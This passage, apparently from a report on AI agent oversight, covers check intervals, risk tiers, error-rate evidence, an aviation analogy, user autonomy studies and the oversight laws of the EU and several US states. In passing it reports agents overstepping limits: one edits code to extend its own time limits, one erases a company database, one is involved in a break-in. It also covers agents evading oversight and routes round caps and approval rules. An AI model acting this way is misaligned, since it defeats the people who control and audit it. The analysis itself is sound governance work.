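A run's place in the grid sets the minimum checks for the whole run, but individual actions may need more. *Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) assigns tiers to actions by their stakes and reversibility. In finance, for example, an agent may read an account balance freely, pay a scheduled bill if it notifies the user, and make a large transfer only after approval. Signing a contract requires authorisation from several people. A company can use a list like this to decide which actions the agent must hold for approval.

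### A five-minute run

Suppose an employee asks an agent to file an expense claim from a few receipts. The agent takes 17 actions in five minutes. A wrong amount does little harm and the finance department can correct it, so the run belongs in the top left cell.

The employee compares the claim with the receipts before submitting it, which takes about a minute. The finance department re-examines one claim in 20 each month. Nobody needs to check halfway through, because even if this agent made errors as often as the supplier agent and those errors spread as fast, the expected damage from 17 unchecked actions would be about 6 cents.

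A short run can still need a check beforehand. If the agent in this five-minute run could also pay a $9,000 invoice, the run would move to the top right cell, and a person would have to approve the payment.

### A ten-hour run

The supplier agent's overnight run belongs in the middle cell, because a wrong merger does more damage the longer it goes unnoticed. If the run starts at 9 p.m., the plan could look like this.

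| Time | Check |
|---|---|
| 8:45 p.m. | A clerk reviews the plan, confirms the rule about tax numbers and makes a backup |
| All night | The agent holds back irreversible actions and continues with other records |
| All night | A program stops the run if the agent merges companies with different tax numbers, exceeds 150 mergers or has three database changes in a row rejected |
| 11:12 p.m., 1:24 a.m. and 3:36 a.m. | A program compares all new mergers with the official register, and an on-call clerk examines the doubtful ones |
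| 5:48 a.m. | The same check, plus every changed bank detail, before the 6 a.m. payments |
| 7 a.m. | Staff check the last 240 actions, decide on the held actions and accept the night's work |
| Monthly | The company compares all changed records with outside sources and updates its error rate |

The limit of 150 mergers is there because a night with far more than the usual 100 would need shorter intervals.

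The check times come from the $366 schedule built around the 6 a.m. payments. If no clerk is willing to be on call at 1:24 a.m., the company could run the agent from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. instead. It would then have to keep the agent and the staff from editing the same records, but that may be easier than staffing a night shift.

### A five-day run

Suppose the company now wants the agent to move all its supplier information into a new purchasing system. The work takes five days and nights, or 24,000 actions. At the same error rate, the company should expect 12 errors, and there is almost no chance that the agent will finish without making any.

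The run is 12 times as long as the overnight one, but without checks its expected damage is 144 times as high, because there are 12 times as many errors and each lasts 12 times as long on average. The figures below assume that damage keeps growing at $0.80 per action and that every check finds every error.

| Checks | Expected cost of checks and damage |
|---|---|
| One at the end | About $115,000 |
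| One a day | About $23,000 |
| One every 447 actions | About $4,300 |

One real run of this kind lasted even longer, at ten days. Nijkamp and colleagues at Salesforce had an agent reproduce a published machine-learning result, with a person checking in once a day. Before each experiment, the agent wrote down the success criteria, a rule for stopping early and a compute limit. It woke 211 times to review its progress. Because its context was reset 47 times, it kept its plan and the person's decisions in files and reread them.

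At set points, a separate AI session with no memory of the conversation reviewed the plan and the evidence. These 30 reviews produced 7 critical findings, including that a model could pass a test without solving the task. The agent also escalated 25 questions, 9 of which were decisions only the person could make.

The result was correct, but it comes from one successful run, which Nijkamp and colleagues call an existence proof. They don't report how many errors the reviews missed. The reviewer was also an AI model, and it was independent mainly because it started without the conversation. Mistakes partway through a research project also do less harm than mistakes in a supplier database, because nobody makes payments based on a half-finished experiment.

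For the supplier company, a reasonable plan would borrow the daily attendance and the written rules, and add more frequent checks.

Before the run, a clerk divides the records into five batches and writes down what would make each one acceptable, for example that every bank account matches the old system. The agent practises on a copy of the records. It rereads its rules from a file at the start of every batch and after every restart, in case a summary has left one out.

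During the run, a program compares the new records with the old system and the official register at least every 447 actions. Each morning, a clerk examines what the program flagged and accepts or rejects the previous day's batch. The agent can't start the next batch until the clerk has accepted the last one. It also stops after 26 hours unattended, so it won't run alone for two days if the clerk is out sick.

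After the run, the company keeps the old system for a month, and staff compare a sample of new records with suppliers' own invoices. Someone approves deleting the old data only after that, because deletion is the only step that can't be undone.

### How tiers fail

An agent's tier should depend on the job it is doing. A common mistake is to give a product one tier for everything it does. J3016 assigns a level to the feature in use, not to the car, which may have one feature for motorway traffic jams and another for parking. Liu and colleagues also tell users to classify specific systems instead of types. They put a typical assistant that answers questions from company documents in Tier 2, but one that handles regulated data and remembers earlier sessions in Tier 3. The supplier agent should have one tier for correcting postcodes and another for merging companies. The simplest way to do this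 is to assign the tier when someone starts a job, based on the task, the tools and the expected length.

Splitting a task can keep each piece in a low tier even when the pieces add up to a high-risk outcome. Bahidika calls this "tier laundering". If a company requires approval for payments above $1,000, an agent could pay a $9,000 invoice in ten parts of $900 without approval, even though the expected loss is the same as for a single payment. This can happen without bad intent, for example when a main agent divides the work among sub-agents.

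ARC gives a group of agents the tier of its riskiest member, which misses cases where every member is in Tier 2 and only the combined result is dangerous. Limits should therefore apply to totals, such as all payments to one supplier in a week or all actions under one job number. Bahidika proposes detecting such combinations automatically but regards this as the most valuable subject for further research, so deployers can't yet rely on it.

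Splitting a long run is good practice if a real check separates the pieces, as the clerk's acceptance does for the five daily batches.

A low-risk agent can also become high-risk when someone gives it a new tool. If the supplier agent gained access to the payment system, its scores for action authority and reversibility would both rise to 3, but the company's register of agents would still show the old scores. Liu and colleagues call their method a static snapshot and recommend reassessing agents after new integrations or changes in data access. People forget to reassess, so it is safer for the software that launches the agent to compare the agent's current tools and permissions with those on record and block the launch if they differ.

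Longer runs should trigger the same reassessment, but most scales give no reason to do one. If the company let the supplier agent run for five days instead of ten hours, with the same tools and staff role, its level would not necessarily change on any of the five main scales, and its ARC tier would stay the same. A deployer can correct this by recording a maximum number of unattended actions next to each agent's tier and treating any increase as a change of tier that needs its own evidence.

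## Deciding when an agent may run longer without a check

A company can justify a longer check interval by showing that its agent's errors have become rarer or less harmful. The improvement has to be large, because the interval grows only with the square root of the improvement. To double the supplier agent's interval from 447 to 894 actions, the company would have to cut the error rate by three quarters, from 0.0005 to 0.000125, or the damage per action from $0.80 to $0.20. It might reduce the damage by changing the database so that staff can undo a merger and all its copies at once. To show that the error rate has fallen, it would have to check a lot of the agent's work.

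### The rule of three

An agent with no recorded errors can still make them. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave surgeons a simple rule for complications they have never seen. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is about 3/n, provided n is above 30.

This "rule of three" follows from the probability that an agent with error rate e completes n actions without an error, which is (1 − e)^n. That probability is 5% when e is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An agent with a higher error rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing all n actions without an error.

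Suppose the company installs a new version of the supplier agent and wants to show that its error rate is below 0.0005. The company needs about 6,000 error-free actions (3/0.0005), which is three nights of work. If it finds errors, it needs more actions.

| Errors found | Actions to show a rate below 0.0005 | Actions to show a rate below 0.000125 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 24,000 |
| 1 | 9,500 | 38,000 |
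| 2 | 12,600 | 50,400 |
| 3 | 15,500 | 62,000 |

Doubling the interval therefore takes four times as much evidence as keeping it.

These figures assume that the company checks every action and misses no errors. When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess medical research, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long. Actions that were approved without being read provide no evidence, however many there are. If the company's check catches 80% of errors, it needs 7,500 clean actions instead of 6,000.

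An agent's error rate also has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. An agent with an error rate of exactly 0.0005, or one error in 2,000 actions, would complete 6,000 actions without an error only 5% of the time. For an 80% chance, it would need a rate of about one error in 27,000 actions.

The upper limit is not the best estimate of the error rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that treating it as one can lead to poor decisions later, and recommends combining the clean record with whatever else is known. When little else is known, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. After 6,000 clean actions, two standard assumptions give best intervals between checks of about 775 and 1,095 actions, while the upper limit gives 447. If 775 is right, checking every 447 actions creates about 15% more overhead than necessary,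 which is reasonable for a new agent.

### Why short runs don't add up to a long one

The same rule applies to whole runs. Suppose the company wants to show that fewer than 1% of five-day runs fail badly, for example by sending payments to the wrong companies. It needs about 300 runs without such a failure, which would take 1,500 days, or just over four years, if done one after another. At METR's estimated doubling time of 131 days, the length of task that models can complete would double 11 times in that time, and the company would surely have replaced the model before the test ended.

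Running ten copies at once would cut the test to five months. But the rule of three requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* points out. Ten copies with the same instructions and the same outdated company register could all fail for the same reason, so they provide less evidence than ten unrelated runs.

Overnight runs can't replace the 300 five-day runs, even though 3,600 nights would contain the same number of actions, 7.2 million. Each night ends after 2,000 actions. Staff then correct the records and the agent starts again with a fresh context, so overnight runs provide no evidence about how it behaves beyond that point. If the agent always lost its rule about tax numbers after 30 hours, when the software summarises its history for the third time, it could complete 3,600 nights without this failure and still fail in every five-day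 run.

The error rate may also rise late in a run, and some outside events, such as a password expiring or a weekly database update, may never happen during a short run. Khanal and colleagues found that some models moved several places in the reliability ranking between medium and very long tasks, so the best agent for an overnight job may not be the best for a five-day job. They also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making coherent progress and, for example, repeats the same tool calls. The strongest models had the most meltdowns, in up to 19% of runs. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to those models' more ambitious strategies.

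The company needs some full-length runs, but they don't have to be unsupervised in the live system. The agent can work for five days on a copy of the records while a program logs its errors without correcting them. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* cautions that results from a test environment apply only to that environment unless someone has defined when they carry over. For the supplier agent, the copy would need the same tools as the live system, realistic rejections from the database, and records that change while the agent works.

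Thirty clean trials of this kind would put the upper limit on the rate of bad failures at about 10%. That's too high to leave the agent alone for five days, but it may be acceptable if a clerk still has to accept each day's batch.

### How regulators let twin-engine planes fly further

Aviation regulators faced a similar decision about planes with two engines. If one engine fails over the ocean, the plane has to reach an airport on the other. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore requires two-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of an airport, at single-engine speed, unless they have special approval. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes how the agency extended the limit as engines became more reliable. The agency allowed 75 minutes on some Caribbean routes in 1977, up to 120 minutes under guidance issued in 1985, and up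 to 180 minutes from 1988.

The required reliability depends on the diversion time, which is how long the plane might need to reach an airport. In the table, the approval rates come from the FAA's *Appendix K* and apply to all planes worldwide with the same airframe and engine. The review rates come from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS* (2008) and apply to a single airline's fleet. Both are 12-month averages of in-flight engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours.

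| Diversion time | Highest rate for approval | Rate above which the airline must review its operations |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05, with fixes planned to reach 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A manufacturer that relies on service experience normally needs at least 250,000 engine-hours. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, that includes only five shutdowns, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.04. Besides the count, the FAA requires the manufacturer to report the circumstances and cause of each shutdown, and to test whether a crew can divert safely with one engine off and other systems failing.

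Airlines had to progress in steps too. Under the 1988 guidance, they normally needed 12 months of experience with the plane for 120-minute approval, and another 12 months at that level before moving to 180. The FAA's current *Appendix P to Part 121* requires 24 months at 180 minutes or more, including 12 at 240, before an airline can go beyond 240 minutes.

Monitoring continues after approval. Airlines must report shutdowns within 96 hours. If their shutdown rate exceeds the limit in the last column, they must look for common causes and report within 30 days. They can't substantially change the maintenance or training procedures that qualified them until the FAA has reviewed the changes. The FAA can also withdraw a plane's approval.

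Extended flights by two-engine aircraft grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the engine shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level. Engines might have improved without the rules for these flights, but the record shows that a regulator can extend a limit in stages while keeping the risk under control.

The FAA also created a faster route with the Boeing 777, which could qualify without service experience. The manufacturer has to show that it has removed the design faults of earlier planes, and the test programme must include flights and diversions of the maximum length. For an agent, the equivalent would be the five-day trials on a copy of the records.

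### Where the comparison fails

The aviation limit controls how far a plane may be from help, not how long it may go without supervision, because the crew is on board throughout. A closer equivalent for the supplier agent would be the time staff need to restore a correct database.

Failures are also much easier to count in aviation. A crew notices when an engine shuts down, but a bad merger can go unnoticed for weeks. An agent's record can therefore look good simply because nobody has checked it.

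A twin-engine plane can fly on one engine, so the FAA's risk model multiplies the small probabilities of each engine failing, assuming the failures are independent. To keep them independent, the maintenance rules restrict work on the same system of both engines during one visit. If the airline can't avoid it, a different technician must work on each engine, or a second qualified person must supervise. The supplier agent has no backup, and another copy of the same model would share many of its faults.

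The airline numbers don't apply to AI agents either. A rate of 0.02 means one shutdown in 50,000 engine-hours, while the supplier agent makes an error every 10 hours. Airlines can pool their experience because they fly the same engines for many years, but two companies that use the same AI model may give it different instructions, tools and records, and both may replace it within months. A thousand agents could accumulate 250,000 hours in less than 11 days, but those hours would be weak evidence about an agent that does different work.

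The parts worth copying are the gradual steps, the separate record for each configuration, and the monitoring after approval.

### How users give agents more autonomy

Claude Code users decide how much to supervise it, and Anthropic's February 2026 study found that their habits change with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

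Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but other causes may contribute. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some people may have taken a while to change the setting. The data cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent probably stopped using it long before they reached 750 sessions.

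More interruptions don't necessarily mean that users catch more errors, because someone may interrupt when Claude is slow or when they have changed their mind. In the interruptions Anthropic classified, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and stopping Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%.

Claude also stops itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These pauses help when the agent recognises that it is unsure, but they won't prevent a merger that the agent wrongly considers correct.

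Users' knowledge of the task, in addition to their knowledge of the tool, seems to matter. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions, with Claude rating each user's command of the task. A novice's prompt typically led to about 5 actions and an expert's to about 12. Sessions ended in verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time for novices and 28% to 33% of the time for users rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices' and 15% of experts' ended in verified success.

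These differences remained when Anthropic compared similar kinds of work, although Claude inferred both expertise and success from the same transcripts. The differences suggest that the supplier company should consider who is supervising the agent before letting it run longer. A clerk who knows the suppliers is better placed to give clear instructions and rescue a failing job than someone who has only used the agent longer.

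### Do models have unused autonomy?

Anthropic concludes from its February study that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence is that the longest turns have steadily grown longer.

Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is better evidence than the comparison with METR's time horizon because it concerns real work. But Claude judged which sessions succeeded. Anthropic also released newer models during those months, so the improvement may reflect better models rather than unused ability in the old ones.

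The main objection is that an agent can be capable without being reliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks, measuring whether agents behave the same way on repeated attempts, cope with small changes in their surroundings, predict their own failures, and avoid severe harm. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy improved considerably but overall reliability improved only slightly.

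Rabanser and colleagues' measure of consistent results shows how reliability can differ from average success. If p is the agent's success rate on a task, its consistency score is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They leave safety out of the overall score because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

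A low reliability score doesn't necessarily mean an agent needs more checks, because an agent that reaches the right answer by different routes loses points for variation. An agent that always fails still scores 1 for consistent results. The study predates the models of late 2026, so its finding of slow progress may be out of date, but its distinction between capability and reliability still holds.

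Anthropic's claim and the objection can both be true. A programmer who approves every edit in a project with good automated tests could probably let the agent run longer. That doesn't show that a company can leave an agent alone with its supplier records, where few errors are obvious. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its strongest findings come from software work and may not apply elsewhere. Each deployer has to show that its own agent can handle more autonomy before granting it.

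### A procedure for promotion

Several recent frameworks propose rules for giving agents more autonomy and taking it away. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) requires evidence of competence for each skill and a person's recorded authorisation, so an agent can't give itself more autonomy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) also widens authority one step at a time within a class of actions, and evidence from one class doesn't count towards another. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), on agents that repair computer networks, requires good performance on every measure for a minimum period.

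For the supplier company, a procedure for doubling the interval to 894 actions could go as follows.

1. Define what the promotion covers: the model version, instructions, tools, kind of work and new maximum number of unattended actions.
2. Set the test beforehand, for example 24,000 actions with no harmful error. With a check that catches 80% of errors, the test needs 30,000 actions, or 15 nights.
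3. Keep the old interval during the test, and compare every action's result with evidence the agent didn't produce.
4. Run trials at the new length on a copy of the records, without correcting errors along the way.
5. Have someone who doesn't benefit from faster work review the results and sign the decision.

Setting the test beforehand prevents the company from waiting for a lucky streak. An agent with an error rate of 0.000125 has a 5% chance of completing 24,000 clean actions. If the company retested it after every failure, the agent would have a 79% chance of passing at least once in 30 attempts. After a failed test, the company should find and fix the cause before testing again.

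Assessing each kind of work separately can make it much easier to justify longer runs. In the company's review of 40,000 past actions, only 3 of the 16 errors came from the 38,000 actions that weren't mergers. Allowing for errors the review missed, the upper limit on the error rate for that work is about 0.00026 per action. Even at that rate, the best interval would be about 630 actions. The company could therefore lengthen the interval for runs without mergers, but only after confirming the result on new nights, because it chose this division after seeing the errors.

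### Checks after promotion

After promoting an agent to longer runs, the company should continue deep checks, in which someone compares a whole stretch of work with outside sources. Ordinary checks can keep missing the same kind of error, so an agent with a clean record may still be making errors. The company should choose the stretches at random and not tell the agent or the staff who do the ordinary checks which ones it chose.

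*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, recommends that teams without historical data start by checking a 20% sample of the work and reduce the share as the error rate becomes clear. For the supplier agent, 20% is 400 actions a night. If the error rate rose to 0.00125, that sample would include an error every two nights on average. A 5% sample would include one every eight nights, so the company should reduce the share slowly.

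### When to return to shorter intervals

HAIF makes promotion slow and demotion fast, and any team member can trigger a demotion without formal approval. The supplier company's costs support this. Suppose its agent has been promoted to a check every 894 actions because its error rate was 0.000125. If that rate hasn't changed, returning to a check every 447 actions would cost about $45 a night. But if the rate has risen tenfold, keeping the longer interval would cost about $357 a night more than returning to the shorter one.

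| Event | Immediate response | What restores the longer interval |
|---|---|---|
| The model or its instructions change | Return to 447 actions | A new test of the changed agent |
| The agent gets a new tool or permission | Approve each use of the tool and return to 447 actions for other work | A separate record for the tool and a new test of the whole agent |
| A severe error or security incident occurs | Stop the agent, then restart with the shorter interval | A confirmed cause, a fix and a new test |
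| Checks find seven errors within 24,000 actions | Return to 447 actions | A fix and a new test |

The limit of seven errors allows for chance. At an error rate of 0.000125, the company should expect three errors in 24,000 actions and would find seven or more only about 3% of the time. If the rate returned to 0.0005, the company would find seven or more about 95% of the time, assuming its checks caught every error. Even a single severe error should trigger demotion.

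If a new model makes the agent worse, the company can find out sooner by having the agent repeat a fixed set of past jobs. *Soei* (2026), a system for recording the evidence behind coding agents' work, proposes such replays and automatic demotion when a result crosses its limit. Passing the replays isn't enough to restore the longer interval, because the old jobs may not include what the new model gets wrong. The company should also lock the model version in its settings where the provider allows it, so that an update can't take effect during a run.

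An agent that keeps switching between shorter and longer check intervals is hard to supervise, so the *Assurance-Conditioned* framework suggests a cooling-off period before promoting it again. For the supplier company, the 15 nights of the new test would serve as that period.

HAIF also calls for demoting an agent when there aren't enough people to check its work. But a shorter interval means more checks, and a company whose clerk is out sick may be unable to do them. The company should then run the agent for fewer hours or give it only its safest tasks until the clerk returns.

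## Setting and judging legal requirements for checks

So far, the supplier company has chosen its own check intervals and judged its own evidence. A law could take away some of that choice. The laws covered here regulate AI systems or the companies that develop them, rather than individual runs, and none limits how long an agent may run unattended.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires the provider (the company that develops the system) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build oversight measures into the system or tell the deployer which measures to take.

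The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it, and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also help them stay aware of their tendency to trust the system too much. This last requirement is weak because they can know about this tendency and still approve dangerous commands.

Article 14 prescribes a specific check in only one case. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Law enforcement and border authorities are exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

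For all other high-risk systems, the article sets no check interval. It requires that people be able to oversee the system. An agent running overnight could arguably meet that requirement if it has a working stop button, even while the clerk responsible for it is asleep.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of deployers. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers who have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. They must also report serious incidents immediately and keep any system logs they control for at least six months.

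Article 26 doesn't set an interval either, but it requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions. If a provider wrote "check the results at least every 500 actions" in them, that interval would probably bind every deployer. A regulator could get much of the effect of a new law by asking providers to include such an interval.

The supplier agent is probably not high-risk, because correcting suppliers' addresses isn't among the areas listed in Annex III of the Act. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, those areas include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. If the company used the same model to rank job applicants, Articles 14 and 26 would probably apply.

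The EU AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems don't apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, delayed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, for the areas in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them, and calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary". The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether to designate it as posing systemic risk, a designation that brings extra duties for the model's provider. The technical standards that European standards bodies are drafting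 for the Act could add more detailed rules. *AI Agents Under EU Law* compares those drafts with what agents do, and finds that reinforcement learning may teach agents to evade oversight, which is a problem for any oversight rule.

### State laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois regulate the companies that train the most powerful models. The New York and Illinois laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. The supplier company only uses a model, so these laws put no duties on it.

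California's SB 53 came first, and since January 2026 it has required the most advanced developers to publish a safety framework, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents (summarised in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards and only makes developers explain whether and how they manage these risks. An earlier version would also have required annual audits by outsiders, according to another Assembly analysis.

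New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the final text in the New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, a large developer's framework must describe how it manages risks from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and breaking its own framework counts as a violation. A developer could therefore be fined if its framework promises to check internal agents every two hours and it fails to do so. This may encourage developers to write vague frameworks that avoid such specific promises.

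New York's requirements could still become more specific. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White) explains that the law gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

Illinois's SB 315 requires an outside audit, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a shift from companies' own reports to independent verification. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that some duties, including the audit, start a year later.

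The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and must assess the developer's internal controls and explain any material deviations from the law in a signed report. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

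These are good rules for keeping the auditor independent, but the auditor mainly checks whether the developer follows a framework that the developer wrote. The law lists ten topics that a framework must cover, and check intervals aren't among them. An auditor could therefore find a developer fully compliant even if nobody looks at its overnight agents until morning. The assessment of internal controls is the most promising part, because an auditor could use it to test whether the developer's everyday checks find errors.

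### When the reporting deadlines start

California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack. New York allows 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422*, that period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe it has. Illinois also allows 72 hours from reasonable belief. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

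None of these deadlines limits how long an incident can go unnoticed. A developer that reads its logs once a year can discover an incident after 11 months and still report it on time. The deadlines may even slightly discourage frequent checks, because a developer only has to report the incidents it finds.

The definitions are also narrow. In New York and Illinois, a critical safety incident involves death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The deletion of PocketOS's database and the false police tip fall far short of that threshold. The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to classify because it might count as deception of the developer. That category excludes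 tests designed to elicit such behaviour, but the exclusion may not apply because OpenAI designed its tests to measure hacking skills.

The New York and Illinois laws come closest to addressing unattended runs in their definition of catastrophic risk, which includes cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Neither law defines "meaningful" or mentions how long the model has been running.

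### Singapore's framework and NIST

Singapore's IMDA has published a framework specifically for AI agents. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the framework advises organisations to define the points where a person must approve an action, carry out regular audits, monitor agents in real time, and counter people's tendency to trust automation too much. This is closer to a schedule of checks than anything in the American laws. But CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes the framework as a best-practice guide, and each organisation decides how often to check.

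The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards and guidance, and its work on agents isn't binding. It could still influence large developers, because New York and Illinois require them to describe how they incorporate national standards into their frameworks. If NIST published a method for setting check intervals, those developers would have to address it publicly, although they could explain why they don't follow it.

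| Law or framework | Deadline for reporting the most serious incidents | Limit on unattended time | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Immediately after the deployer identifies one | None | Each high-risk system, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | None | Frontier developers, since January 2026 |
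| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | None | Frontier developers, from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | None | Frontier developers, from January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary guidance | None | Organisations that deploy agents |

### Four ways to write a requirement

A regulator that wanted to close this gap could require human approval, cap the time an agent runs unattended, set a maximum detection delay, or require a certificate. These rules would work differently for the supplier agent. The costs below assume that each check catches 80% of errors. The cheapest schedule is then a check every 365 actions, which costs about $438 a night, including the damage from errors.

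#### Mandatory human approval

Having a person approve every action, at a minute each and an assumed wage of $30 an hour, would cost about $1,000 a night, more than twice as much as the cheapest schedule. It would probably also catch few errors, since people approve almost everything once they have seen enough requests.

Scripts get around this rule, because an agent that writes one script to merge ten pairs of records needs only one approval. Restarting the agent or splitting the run doesn't, because every action still needs approval. A faster model makes the rule harder to follow, since at twice the speed the requests arrive every nine seconds.

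An inspector can easily confirm that someone pressed "approve", but not that anyone read the request. Mandatory approval therefore works best for a short list of irreversible actions, such as large payments and permanent deletions.

#### A cap on unattended time

A two-hour cap would suit the supplier agent almost perfectly, but only by coincidence. The agent takes 400 actions in that time, and checking at that interval costs about $440 a night. If a new model worked twice as fast, the same cap would allow 800 actions between checks, and the cost of 2,000 actions would rise to $580. A model ten times as fast would finish the whole night's work in an hour, so the cap would never require a check partway through. A coding agent like the one that erased PocketOS's database in nine seconds would also be well within the limit.

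A company could also restart the agent every 119 minutes, or divide the records among four agents that each stay under the cap but together take 1,600 actions in two hours. To prevent this, the rule would have to count all of a job's actions under one job number, as the company's own logs should. Counting this way would also remove the advantage of a faster model.

The agent might get around a cap. Passi and Singh recount that when Sakana AI tested its research agent, the AI Scientist, some experiments exceeded their time limits, and the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A separate program that the agent can't edit should therefore enforce any cap.

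It's easy to verify that a company obeys a cap on the time between checks, because the log records when each check took place. It's harder to tell whether a check was any good, so a company could comply with a two-hour cap by having someone glance at the screen every two hours.

#### A maximum detection delay

A performance standard specifies the required result and lets the deployer decide how to achieve it. For example, the regulator could require the supplier company to show that it finds 95% of harmful errors within 500 actions. At $0.80 per action, an error found within that limit can do at most $400 of damage before discovery.

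Checking every 250 actions gives the clerk two chances to catch each error within the limit. If the checks miss errors independently, they find 96% in time, and the night costs about $470, which is $32 more than the cheapest schedule. If the clerk misses the same errors every time, the checks find only 80%, so the company fails the standard and has to add a different kind of check.

Showing that the company meets the standard is harder than meeting it. By the rule of three, the company would need to plant about 60 errors and find every one in time. A company that finds 96% of errors on average would pass only about 9% of the time. With 12 checks a night, it would find 99.2% and pass about 62% of the time, but each night would cost $580. A fairer test would use more planted errors and allow a few misses.

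Restarting the agent or splitting its run doesn't help a company pass, because a planted error stays in the database whatever happens to the session. Planting errors that are easy to catch does help, so the inspector should choose some of the planted errors. Faster models don't affect a rule that counts actions, but if the rule counts hours, the company should repeat the calculation whenever the agent's speed changes.

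The regulator also has to choose the limit, and the deployer's own cost estimate is a poor guide because it may leave out losses to suppliers and other outsiders. The regulator could set a maximum loss per error that includes those losses, and have each deployer work out what delay keeps its agent's errors below that maximum.

#### Certification

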